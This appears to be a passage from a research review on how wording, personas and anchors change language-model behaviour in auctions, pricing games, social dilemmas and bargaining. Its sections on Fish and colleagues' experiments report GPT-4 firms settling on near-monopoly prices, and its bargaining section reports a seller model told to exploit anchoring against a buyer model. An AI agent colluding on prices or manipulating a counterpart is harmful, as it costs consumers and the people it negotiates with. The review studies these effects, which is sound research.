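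In some second-price auctions, risk aversion should lower bids. Pease and Whitmeyer, in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026), analyse bidders who know what they will have if they lose but face a gamble if they win. A higher bid then exposes them to more risk, so greater risk aversion favours lower bids. This applies to a bidder for the lamp that may turn out to be broken, but not to one whose prompt states the item's exact value.

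I think the models most likely produce these results because they associate caution with small numbers and daring with large ones. This would be easy to test by using the same personas in a first-price auction, where caution should raise Dana's bid from $20 to about $21.80. If the cautious persona lowered bids there too, the models would be responding to the association rather than to the risk.

Whether this counts as bias also depends on what the user meant. Someone who writes "be careful with my money" may want an agent that spends little, even if it misses some bargains, and a low bid would then be right for them. The coin-toss persona doesn't allow that reading, because its wording specifies the kind of caution. Most users will be less precise, so an evaluator would have to find out what they wanted before calling a low bid biased.

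### Sellers with a reserve price

A seller's attitude to risk can legitimately change its best choice. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had models sell an item in 60 consecutive second-price auctions, each with one, four, seven or ten computerised buyers. Before each auction, the model set a reserve price from 0 to 100, the lowest price at which it would sell. If only one buyer was willing to pay that much, that buyer paid the reserve price, and if none was, the seller earned nothing.

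With a single buyer, the reserve price is a gamble, since a higher one earns more but is less likely to produce a sale. In the distribution that the instructions describe, the average buyer will pay up to 25, and the chance that a buyer will not pay *r* is (*r*/100)^(1/3). A seller who wants the highest average profit should maximise

*r* × (1 − (*r*/100)^(1/3)),

which gives a reserve price of about 42. If the seller instead values a profit of *x* at *x* to the power *a*, as in the calculation for Dana's first-price bid, the best reserve price is 100 × (3*a*/(3*a* + 1))³. The cautious character from the coin toss should then ask for about 33 and the daring one about 52.

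Feng and colleagues ran 40 simulated sellers for each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A risk-seeking instruction raised the sellers' reserve prices, as it should, but a risk-averse instruction left them close to their default level. Feng and colleagues infer that the models are conservative by default. Without either instruction, reserve prices averaged 23.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.1 for GPT-4o, compared with 27.3 for human participants in the original experiment.

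Some of this looks more like a mistake than a preference for caution. With only one buyer, GPT-4o set an average reserve price of 2. Under the distribution above, a price of 2 earns about 1.5 per auction, while the cautious character's 33 earns about 10.2 and the risk-neutral 42 earns about 10.5. A seller would have to be extremely risk-averse to prefer 2. Asking a model that prices this low to take more risk may well increase its profit, just as the daring persona seems to have helped the models that were underbidding.

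The instructions also gave the model much of the answer. The risk-seeking one said to prioritise "higher-risk reservation prices for the potential of higher profit", and the risk-averse one said to prioritise "lower-risk reservation prices". Both mention the number that the model has to choose. In a second task, in which the models ordered stock for a shop, the instructions explicitly said to over-order or under-order, and the orders moved accordingly. These results show that models can act on a fairly explicit hint about which way to move a number. This experiment doesn't test whether they can derive a reserve price from an attitude to gambles, which is harder.

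### House buyers with preferences

In *HARBOR*, Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025) gave bidders fuller characters, such as a first-time buyer, an urban dweller or someone looking for a rural home. Three agents with $1,000,000 each compete for ten houses, sold one at a time. The price of each house rises until only one agent is left. Each house has a resale value that the agents don't know, and their own estimates are 10% too high. An agent's profit is the resale value minus the price it paid, so a house is worth the same to every agent, whatever its character. The prompt states that profit is the primary objective.

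In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o-mini, two of the three agents had characters, each suited to three of the houses. Both agents gave their matching houses top priority throughout the auction and repeatedly raised their bids on them, so the characters affected where they bid aggressively. The third agent had no character and gave priority to whichever houses were coming up next. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a persona diverts agents from rational, profit-driven bidding. But the third agent isn't a good example of rational bidding either, because the order of sale doesn't indicate which houses are profitable.

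The profit results have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues express profit as a percentage of what an agent would earn if it won every house at the starting price, and average it over five runs. The third agent earned 34.6% without a character and 31.8% with a character different from its rivals'. But in the second condition the two rivals earned 32.4% and 23.6%, even though they ran on the same model and had the same number of matching houses. If two similar agents can differ by almost nine points, a drop of 2.8 points is weak evidence that a persona lowers profit.

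There is better evidence that shared preferences reduce profit. When all three agents had the same character, the third agent's profit fell to 25.2%, and the three agents' average fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. Agents that want the same houses push up the prices they pay, which would explain the drop.

An agent with a strong preference may also reveal it through its bids. After each house, one agent used the bids and the description of the house to score how well each rival fitted ten possible characters. Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the true characters using KL divergence, which the robustness score earlier also used and where zero is a perfect match. The guesses improved as more houses suited the rivals' characters and got worse with five or more bidders. They were also closer for rivals with a mixture of two characters than for rivals with one, which Jiang and colleagues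 attribute to more predictable behaviour. However, an even guess across the ten characters scores 1.60 for a mixture and 2.30 for a single character, so part of the difference comes from the measure itself.

In a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent that knew its rivals' characters earned 26.2%, up from 23.5%. When it also received strategic advice, such as bidding on a house that a rival wants in order to drain the rival's budget, it earned 35.8%, or 32.5% if it had to infer the characters. Jiang and colleagues did not test the advice alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from knowing the rivals' preferences. The gain disappeared when every agent could do the same. The agent then earned 22.7%, even though it could also consider how its rivals saw it.

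The auction's goal matters more than these percentages to someone deciding whether to give a bidding agent a character. A family that wants a rural home should want its agent to pay more for one, since the resale value doesn't reflect that preference. The preference is a mistake only if the aim is to resell at a profit, and the prompt in this study included both the preference and that aim.

### Personality traits and gambles

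*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the attitude to risk a model takes on when it adopts a character, which none of the studies above did, though it used gambles and not auctions. It asked models what guaranteed sum was worth as much as a given gamble. For a 90% chance of $100, a risk-neutral model should answer $90 and a cautious one should answer less. It then fitted the answers to the equations of prospect theory, in which a gain of *x* is worth *x*^α and a loss of the same size is worth −λ*x*^β. An α below 1 indicates caution about gains, like the exponent in Dana's case, and a λ above 1 indicates loss aversion. The equations also allow for giving too much weight to small probabilities.

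Most of the models were risk-neutral by default. Hartley and colleagues then wrote prompts that strengthened or weakened the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Openness influenced risk-taking the most, as in studies of people. Less advanced models were inconsistent. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4-Turbo's risk-taking changed steadily when the prompt made a personality adjective stronger or weaker, but not when it replaced the adjective with its opposite.

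That version also reports a problem with how earlier researchers had measured risk attitudes. They gave the model a list of guaranteed sums and asked which ones it would accept instead of a gamble. Under personality prompts, GPT-4o often accepted or rejected the whole list. Someone who used only this method might have concluded that personality prompts produce extreme risk attitudes, when the model was actually failing to answer the question properly.

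The risk-neutral result for GPT-4o suggests that general caution does not explain why it bid $3.28 below value in second-price auctions and asked a lone buyer for a price of 2. If it values simple gambles at their average payoff, its low bids and prices probably come from poor rules of thumb for bidding and pricing. A prompt calibrated on gambles may therefore not produce the corresponding behaviour in an auction, so researchers who need a bidder with a particular risk attitude should check its bids directly.

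### What a persona experiment can show

As of 2026, controlled tests of gender, nationality, profession or expertise as personas in auctions are hard to find. Feng and colleagues came close to such a test by giving each simulated seller the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. The simulated sellers' reserve prices varied much less than the humans' (standard deviations of 7.6 to 11.7, compared with 23.2). This suggests that the profiles had little effect, but the attributes varied together, so their individual effects can't be separated.

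The closest evidence comes from other tasks. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-7B offered 46% to 48% of the money on average, whatever the genders of the two players. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) found that personas based on data about people's traits shifted models' responses to offers towards the human concern for fairness, though the effects differed between models.

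*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tested hotel choices. Telling a model that it was a student generally lowered what it would pay for extra comforts, which is reasonable because students tend to have less money. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, when playing a student, chose the cheapest room every time. This is closer to a caricature, since real students presumably pay for a better room if the extra cost is small enough. It also made the model's willingness to pay impossible to estimate, because no price difference was small enough to change its choice.

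Persona effects are easier to judge in an auction with a dominant strategy than in these tasks. In the hotel task, a change in the answer could reflect the persona's preferences. In a second-price auction with private values, a cautious character and a daring one who value the item equally should submit the same bid, so a gap between them shows that at least one bid is wrong. This is the firmest conclusion that persona experiments support, but it applies only to the tested combination of model and prompt, and it doesn't identify what in the prompt caused the gap.

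The cause is hard to establish because the same character can have different effects depending on how the prompt conveys it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared prompts that stated a user's age, gender or other attributes with prompts that only hinted at them, through a name or a past conversation. In one comparison, the difference between users aged 35 to 54 and users over 55 was 0.009 when the user's message stated the age, and 0.019 in the opposite direction when the model had to infer it from a conversation written by a person. Both differences are small, but the paper marks them as statistically significant. A researcher who had tested only one of these prompts would have reported an age effect and missed that its direction could reverse.

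A persona can also change how well a model performs. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Polignano and colleagues gave an Italian language model different roles and set it tasks that included finding a square root. The model sometimes got surprisingly close when playing a pirate, and its largest error came with its default prompt. If a persona can change arithmetic, a shift in bids after adding one might reflect better or worse calculation rather than the character's preferences. Findings on the size of persona effects conflict. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) cites one study in which persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in human judgements about texts, and other studies that found contradictory effects within a single experiment, apparently because of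 how the prompts were structured.

Researchers who want to use personas as substitutes for people need human data for comparison. A model assigned a cautious persona underbids by $4.71, but there is no theoretical reason to expect cautious people to do the same. In the human experiment that reduced bidders' risk, second-price bids hardly changed.

Most of these results come from models that are now old. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids differed from their value by only about three cents on average under the standard rules. For these models, they report results only for descriptions of the rules, not for frames or risk personas. A model that can prove that truthful bidding is best may ignore a cautious persona or treat it as a reason not to bid truthfully. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices as a student suggest that a newer model can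 still take a character too far.

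## Wording effects where the best action depends on others

Persona effects were easy to judge in a second-price auction because the best bid doesn't depend on what rivals bid, but in a first-price auction it does. If Dana had good reason to think that neither rival would go above $12, she should have bid just over $12 for the lamp, not $20. A shop's best price also depends on its rivals, since a price cut that wins customers from a passive rival may start a price war with an alert one. Rewording a prompt can change what a participant expects the others to do, and so change its best action, even if every payoff stays the same. If several participants read the same wording, they may all move to a different outcome.

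### One clause in a first-price auction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. Both copies valued the item at the same amount, *v*, and after each auction they learned whether they had won and how high they would have had to bid to win. In a single auction, both should bid *v* or within a cent of it, because either could top a lower bid by a cent, and this leaves them almost no profit. Over many auctions, they could both do better by keeping their bids low, as long as neither takes advantage of the other.

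Every prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore, including with risky or aggressive bids. The two versions differed in one clause. Version A1 reminded the model that, when it wins, "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits". Version A2 instead reminded it that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". Both statements are true of any first-price auction, so neither tells a bidder who understands the rules anything new.

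Fish and colleagues ran 12 series of auctions with each version. The A2 bidders bid roughly their full value and made an average profit of 0.006*v* per auction. The A1 bidders often bid well below their value and made 0.115*v*, about 19 times as much. The two bidders' profits in an auction add up to the value minus the winning bid, so the average winning bid must have been about 77% of the value under A1 and 99% under A2. A reminder in the bidders' instructions therefore reduced the seller's revenue by about 22% of the item's value.

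A bid deviation measured from *v* would make the A1 bidders look much worse than the A2 bidders, even though they earned far more.

### The same test with prices

The main experiment used a market with two firms, each run by its own copy of GPT-4, which set a price in each of 300 rounds. The copies saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. They could communicate only through prices. With a unit cost of 1, two firms competing in a single round would each charge 1.47 and earn 22.29. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

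The prompts again shared an opening about long-run profit. Version P1 repeated that goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". Version P2 mentioned risky or aggressive options for gathering data, said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and advised against settling on a strategy too early. This pair is harder to interpret than the auction pair, because the prompts differ in several phrases and the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

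Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 rounds. Firms using P2 charged about 1.69 and earned 28.6, well above the competitive level. Firms using P1 charged much more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and earned close to the monopoly profit. P1 also produced higher prices when demand varied at random. When one firm had the better product, the gap was only marginally significant, but that test had just 12 runs per prompt.

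### What the firms expected of each other

Suppose a firm's rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92. Cutting its own price to about 1.66 would raise the firm's profit for that round from about 34 to about 41 and lower the rival's to about 20. If the rival then retaliated and both ended up at 1.47, the firm would earn about 22 in every later round. Whether the cut is a good idea depends on whether the rival would retaliate, and neither prompt gives any evidence about that.

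Fish and colleagues looked for the firms' expectations in the plans each copy wrote for its next round. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war. About 60% of these came from P1 firms, and nearly all were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the firm's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the firm choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Both replacements also erased the firm's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

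The avoidance sentence raised prices more in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020), as expected if P1 firms were already inclined to avoid a price war. P1 firms probably understood that a lower price sells more, because when Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the model whether it does, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes.

The fear of a price war may have been exaggerated. In P1 runs, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the other firm cut its own by an average of only about 0.01 in the next round, and by about 0.02 in the long run if the rival kept its price down. At those rates, a firm that moved permanently from 1.92 to 1.66 would bring its rival down only to about 1.87 and would still earn about 39 per round. This calculation is only suggestive, because a sudden large cut might provoke a harsher response than the small changes behind these averages. But it is consistent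 with what happened when Fish and colleagues paired a P1 firm with a P2 firm: the P2 firm charged less and earned more. The P1 wording is profitable when both firms have it.

Fish and colleagues also tried to lower prices by adding to P2 that profit received sooner is always better. Impatient firms have less reason to fear future retaliation, so they should be more willing to undercut. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. This result is consistent with following the instruction, which did not specify how impatient to be. With the figures above, and assuming permanent retaliation, holding the monopoly price remains worthwhile unless a firm values next round's profit at less than about 39% of this round's, so a mildly impatient firm would have had no reason to change.

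### Newer models and another market

The original experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4 is now an old model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, at a high reasoning setting. It still priced above the competitive level, charging 1.79 on average and earning 27.2 per round. They did not run P2 on it, and the auction results still come only from GPT-4, so it is unknown how much the choice between these prompts matters for current models.

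Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, tested Google's Gemini in a different market, where two firms each decided how much of two products to make and prices depended on total supply. When the prompt used the language of efficiency, each firm had taken over one of the products by the second round. When it used the language of market dominance and aggressive tactics, the firms took five rounds to reach only a partial split. Jain and Kiran conclude that neutral business language can speed up collusion.

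This result points in the same direction as the pricing experiment, where the prompt that mentioned aggressive options also led to tougher competition. But the evidence here is much weaker. Jain and Kiran describe one ten-round run of each setup, with no repeats to measure how much results vary by chance. The competitive prompt also told the firm to maximise profit "by outperforming your competitor", which adds a goal. And specialising isn't necessarily collusion, because firms that can each make one product more cheaply might specialise under ordinary competition.

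### Multiplying every payoff

In the pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues varied the currency unit across runs because they saw no reason to assume that models ignore it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* focused on this kind of change. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation in which each wanted the lowest total penalty. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and the other received 10. The experiment multiplied these penalties by one of ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000. It covered 10,000 games in five languages, and a one-line persona told each player that it was cooperative or selfish.

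| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

In a permutation test with 2,000 shuffles, no shuffle produced a gap as large as the observed one for four of the models, and very few did for Claude. Most of the change came at penalties smaller than the original ones. Grok mostly defected at the smallest scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Averaged over all five models, the gap was only 15.4 points, much smaller than Grok's.

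GPT and Grok cooperated least at the smallest scales, which reluctance to betray a partner does not explain. Because the story stayed the same as the penalties changed, a player willing to accept a few extra units of penalty to avoid betrayal could reasonably choose differently at different scales, but it would cooperate most when the penalties were tiny. The study suggests that models may process fractions differently because fractional payoffs are rare in text, though its design cannot confirm this.

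At the two smallest penalty scales, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. The pattern reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok. The interrogation story may be partly responsible, because the models could have read a "cooperative" suspect as one who helps the police, which in this game means defecting. This would not explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties, and the experiment did not test it with a second story.

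### Adding numbers, removing the story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios about AI risks, each built on a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both sides cooperated in 47% of cases.

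Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the same stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither does. Across 14 models, choices that fit an equilibrium of the game rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that gave the two players the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. The fall was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few others, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction. For comparison, repeating a sample of the original scenarios moved overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

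When the models saw only the payoffs, without the story, they chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91% of the time on average in 490 Prisoner's Dilemma games. The difference from the story versions can't be attributed to framing alone, because the story can involve people who are not players in the game. A minister who accelerates a weapons programme puts such people at risk, and a model that cares about them can reasonably cooperate in the story and defect when it sees only the payoffs. Adding numbers to an intact story is a fairer test, although the numbers state exactly how much better one outcome is than another, while the story only ranks them.

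The order of the options mattered in coordination games, where two players who can't communicate both do well if they pick the same option. With explicit payoffs, the models coordinated 85% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points, though by only 3 to 6 points for some of the more advanced models. Choosing the first option on a list, which would usually be a bias, is a sensible way to coordinate with someone who is looking at the same list. It becomes a mistake only if the player has reason to think that the other's list is in a different order.

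### Two descriptions of one vote

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone picks A or B. People who pick A always survive, while those who pick B survive only if enough others do the same. One version of the prompt first said that anyone who chose A would survive, then warned that B voters might die. The other said that if more than half chose A, the B voters would die, and that if more than half chose B, everyone would survive. Each model answered each version 20 times without seeing the other models' answers.

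The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the wording promised survival and 68.8% when it mentioned everyone. The shift ranged from 10 points for the DeepSeek models, which was not statistically significant, to 100 points for the Mistral models, which went from 0% to 100%. Each model's 20 answers are probably nearly identical because the randomness setting was low, but this doesn't weaken the main result because there were 82 models.

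The two versions are almost equivalent. The first specifies that B voters survive an exact tie and the second leaves a tie undefined, which is unlikely to matter. They differ more in what they suggest other voters will do. Anyone who only wants to survive should pick A under both versions. Someone who also cares about the others has a reason to pick B, but only if the vote could be close, because everyone also survives if everyone picks A. The second version makes a B majority easier to imagine, and expecting one may be right if the other voters read the same text.

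Wording that leads more voters to choose B does not always help the group. If 4.3% of voters choose B, those 4.3% die, and if 68.8% do, nobody dies. Shares in between can lead to more deaths than either. The DeepSeek models chose B in 25% of answers to one version and 35% to the other, so in a vote among them, more people would die under the more cooperative wording.

Answers with a visible reasoning stage shifted much less. The second wording raised the share of B from 0.3% to 25.4% in these answers, compared with 5.4% to 81.1% in the others. Wang and Zhang present this as exploratory, and the two sets of answers may come from different models. They also propose that models are more sensitive to wording when they can't communicate, but they had no communicating group for comparison.

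### A game where a new story changed little

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied groups of seven agents who could each keep 20 tokens or contribute some to a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was divided equally among the group's members. If all seven were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Over 15 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, contributed only 5.4.

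When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then gave both models a narrative version of the instructions, Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting. This is evidence that a new story doesn't always change behaviour, but the comparison concerns broad patterns over time, so it could miss a change of a token or two. Llama was also contributing close to the maximum before the rewording, so a story had little room to raise its contributions. An experiment on models that contribute about half their tokens would be more sensitive.

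### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the rewording, though a small edit can have a large effect. The auction prompts differed in a single clause, which moved the winning bid by about 22% of the item's value. In the story experiments, the big shifts came with cues about how one ought to behave. The clearest case is GPT-4's reversal between the business story and the friendly one, in the data that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed. A story that keeps the relationship between the players the same gives fewer of these cues, and this may be true of the public-goods rewrite.

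The model matters at least as much. Explicit payoffs made the GPT-5 family more self-interested but had no such effect on several other models, and a change of units greatly changed Grok's play but barely affected Claude's. Reasoning before answering does not always protect against wording effects. It was associated with a smaller shift in the vote, but the GPT-5 models, which also reason, were among the most affected by numbers in the AI-risk scenarios. A model that reasons about payoffs may be less affected by a story but more affected by making the payoffs more prominent.

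Repetition can't be relied on to remove wording effects. Players who see each other's choices might correct a first move that the wording had distorted, but in the pricing experiment the gap between P1 and P2 was still there after 250 rounds.

### A change of beliefs or a slip

A bidder that shades its bid after reading the A1 clause might have concluded that its rival will also bid low, or its expectations might be unchanged and it might simply be reacting to the word "lower". The bids look the same in both cases. The most direct way to distinguish the two explanations is to tell the bidder how its rivals will bid. If the prompt tells Dana that two computer programs will each bid a random amount between $0 and $40, her best bid is $20 whatever else the prompt emphasises. If an A1 bidder and an A2 bidder then bid differently, at least one of them has made an error, as would be the case in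 a second-price auction.

Experimenters could also ask each bidder to predict the rival's next bid before choosing its own. If bidders who read the A1 clause predict lower rival bids than those who read A2, and each bids sensibly given its own prediction, the wording probably changed their beliefs. If the predictions are the same but the bids differ, a mistake or a change in the bidder's goal is more likely. Asking for a prediction might itself change the bid, so a control group should bid without making one. A stated prediction can also be a rationalisation. To help test whether it influences the bid, experimenters could replace the model's written expectations and watch what it does next, as Fish and colleagues did with the price-war plans.

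A further test is to tell each bidder what its rival has read. Buyers who know that they share an instruction can reasonably use it to coordinate, just as two players can coordinate by both choosing the first item on a shared list. If a bidder learns from its prompt that the rival has a neutral version, the clause gives it no reason to expect a lower bid from the rival, and lowering its own bid is harder to justify.

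The same question applies to changes of unit. Multiplying every penalty by 100 gives a player no information about its partner, unless the player suspects that the partner is sensitive to units. There is a little evidence against the models reasoning this way, because all five models' moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Playing the models against a program with a published strategy at each of the ten scales would settle whether they respond to the numbers or to each other.

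## Anchors in auctions and simulated bargaining

The test for an anchor uses two prompts that differ only in one uninformative number. Suppose Dana's agent is bidding in a second-price auction for the lamp worth $30 to her. One prompt mentions that the lamp is lot 12, the other that it is lot 48. If the agent bids $28 on average for lot 12 and $31 for lot 48, the bid rose by $3 when the lot number rose by 36, a ratio of about 0.08. A ratio of 0 means that the number had no effect, and a ratio of 1 means that the bid moved as far as the number did. A third prompt without a lot number shows whether the low number lowered bids, the high one raised them, or both.

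Sellers are more likely to use prices as anchors than lot numbers, but prices can be informative. In a second-price auction, a starting price below $30 may raise what Dana pays but doesn't change her best bid. In a first-price auction it can. With two rivals whose values are evenly spread from $0 to $60 and a starting price of *r*, the equilibrium bid for someone with value *v* is

2*v*/3 + *r*³/(3*v*²).

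A starting price of $15 raises Dana's best bid from $20 to $21.25, because the rivals who still take part will bid more. A starting price of $6 raises it by only 8 cents. An experimenter who wants an uninformative starting price can therefore use a second-price auction or keep the price very low.

### People bidding for money

Skillman and Vernarelli (2016), in *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, auctioned money so that bidders would know exactly what the prize was worth. Economics students each bid in four first-price auctions against at least 29 others. In every auction, anyone who made the highest bid, including those who tied, received $60 minus that bid. The auctions differed in how the instructions split the $60 between a "monetary prize" and a "winner's bonus".

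| Stated prize | Bonus | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | None | $45.43 |
| $55 | $5 | $47.69 |
| $50 | $10 | $45.94 |
| $45 | $15 | $43.14 |

Bidders who expect others to understand the game should bid close to $60 in all four auctions. The best evidence of anchoring comes from comparing the $55 and $45 prizes, because those two auctions had the same instructions and ran in random order. Lowering the prize by $10 reduced the average bid by $4.55, or about 45 cents per dollar. Bids also clustered at the stated prize. In each auction with a bonus, 20% to 24% of bids were at the prize or up to a dollar below it, compared with 4% to 10% in the same range in the other auctions.

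Under this explanation, the $60 auction should have attracted the highest bids, but its average was slightly below that of the $50 auction, which ran at the same time. Skillman and Vernarelli also acknowledge that bidders may have treated the bonus as a separate pot of money that they shouldn't spend.

The averages exclude 40 of the 94 participants because they had misunderstood the instructions. Most of them believed they couldn't bid more than $50. Excluding them makes it harder to attribute the remaining effect to confusion about the rules. But the remaining participants' errors cost them very little. A bid of $50 was almost certain to lose because about 27% of all bids were between $59 and $60, but winning would have earned a dollar at most.

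Skillman and Vernarelli also cite studies of online auctions. Ariely and Simonson found that people bid less for a product with a low starting price than for an identical one with a high starting price. Dodonova and Khoroshilov found that people bid more for identical jewellery when it had a higher "buy now" price. Bidders in these auctions may reasonably have taken the seller's price as a clue to what the item was worth.

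The same tests would be easy to run on models, using private values so that the starting price gives no clue about the item's worth. The experiments on models below study bargaining instead, so they don't show how much a starting price, a reserve price or an earlier unrelated bid would change a model's bid in an auction.

### Why a correlation is not enough

In bargaining, the opening offer may act as an anchor. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which models bargain with each other. In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 played 100 games as the buyer and seller of an object. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's maximum price between 60 and 80, and each side knew only its own number. The seller's first price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.716, which Bianchi and colleagues interpret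 as anchoring.

But the seller's cost can produce this correlation without any anchoring. Suppose the seller always opens at its cost plus 30, the buyer ignores the opening price, and both sides hold out equally hard, so they settle halfway between the cost and the buyer's maximum. A higher cost then raises both the opening and final prices. With costs and maximums spread as in this experiment, the rank correlation would be about 0.7, almost exactly what Bianchi and colleagues found. GPT-4 may not have bargained this way, but the correlation is consistent with it.

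The offers themselves give better evidence of a possible anchoring mechanism. Bianchi and colleagues found that each new offer tended to be close to the average of the previous two. Suppose both sides follow this rule exactly after their opening offers. If the seller opens at 70 and the buyer counters with 40, the next offers are 55, 47.50 and 51.25, and the price approaches 50. If the seller opens at 80 and the buyer still counters with 40, the price approaches 53.33. A seller who knew that the buyer followed this rule could profit by opening higher, whatever the seller's own cost.

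When GPT-4 played a buyer whose maximum was about ten times the seller's cost, it offered more than the asking price in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. These offers were mistakes whatever the buyer believed about the seller's cost, because it could have accepted the asking price. The buyer's own high maximum may have acted as the anchor.

### A seller told to anchor

Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested anchoring by changing the prompts given to a simulated seller and buyer. They used 161 products from online classified advertisements and ran two negotiations per product in each of three conditions. In the baseline, the seller and buyer each had a target price and no advice about anchoring. In the second, the researchers explained the anchoring effect to the seller and told it to open above its target.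 In the third, they gave the seller the same instruction but also warned the buyer of the tactic and suggested three defences: focusing on its own target, making a low counteroffer and asking the seller to justify the price.

Takenami and colleagues report results as utility scores. The table converts them into prices, with 0% meaning the buyer's target and 100% the seller's.

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
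|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction to anchor raised the average price by 26 to 44 percentage points, and the warning reversed 16% to 49% of that increase. All differences between conditions were statistically significant.

It is less clear that the high opening number caused the increase. In one example, GPT-4o negotiated the rent for an apartment, with the seller wanting $2,550 and the buyer $1,530. In the baseline, the seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. With the instruction to anchor, it opened $200 higher, at $2,750, and settled $300 higher, at $2,450. The buyer's first two counteroffers were the same both times, $1,530 and about $1,900. The main difference was that the anchoring seller conceded less before the buyer accepted, and it also offered to discuss including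 utilities. The instruction told the seller to gain an advantage, which may have made it a tougher negotiator throughout.

The higher price isn't necessarily a mistake by the buyer either. Its prompt gave a target price and allowed it to pay more if the item was really good or came with other perks. Takenami and colleagues assumed a maximum for each buyer to calculate utility, but left it out of the prompt.

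They also replaced the buyer with a reasoning model and kept the same seller. The next table shows how far the price rose above each buyer's baseline, again as a share of the distance between the two targets.

| Buyer | Rise without a warning | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 22 points |
| o1 | 28 points | 14 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 points | 14 points |
| QwQ | 18 points | 0 points |

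OpenAI's o1 was no more resistant to the tactic than GPT-4o until it received the warning. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, resisted better both with and without the warning, and with it paid about the same as in its baseline. Reasoning therefore seems to help a buyer use a warning, but the evidence that it helps without one comes from a single model. Takenami and colleagues also varied the buyers' Big Five personality traits at random, and found no significant relationship between personality and how much buyers lost to the tactic.

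GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers paid more when the seller anchored, yet rated their satisfaction slightly higher, so asking the agent how the negotiation went would not reveal the loss. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers regarded bringing down an inflated price as a success.

### Setting the opening price from outside

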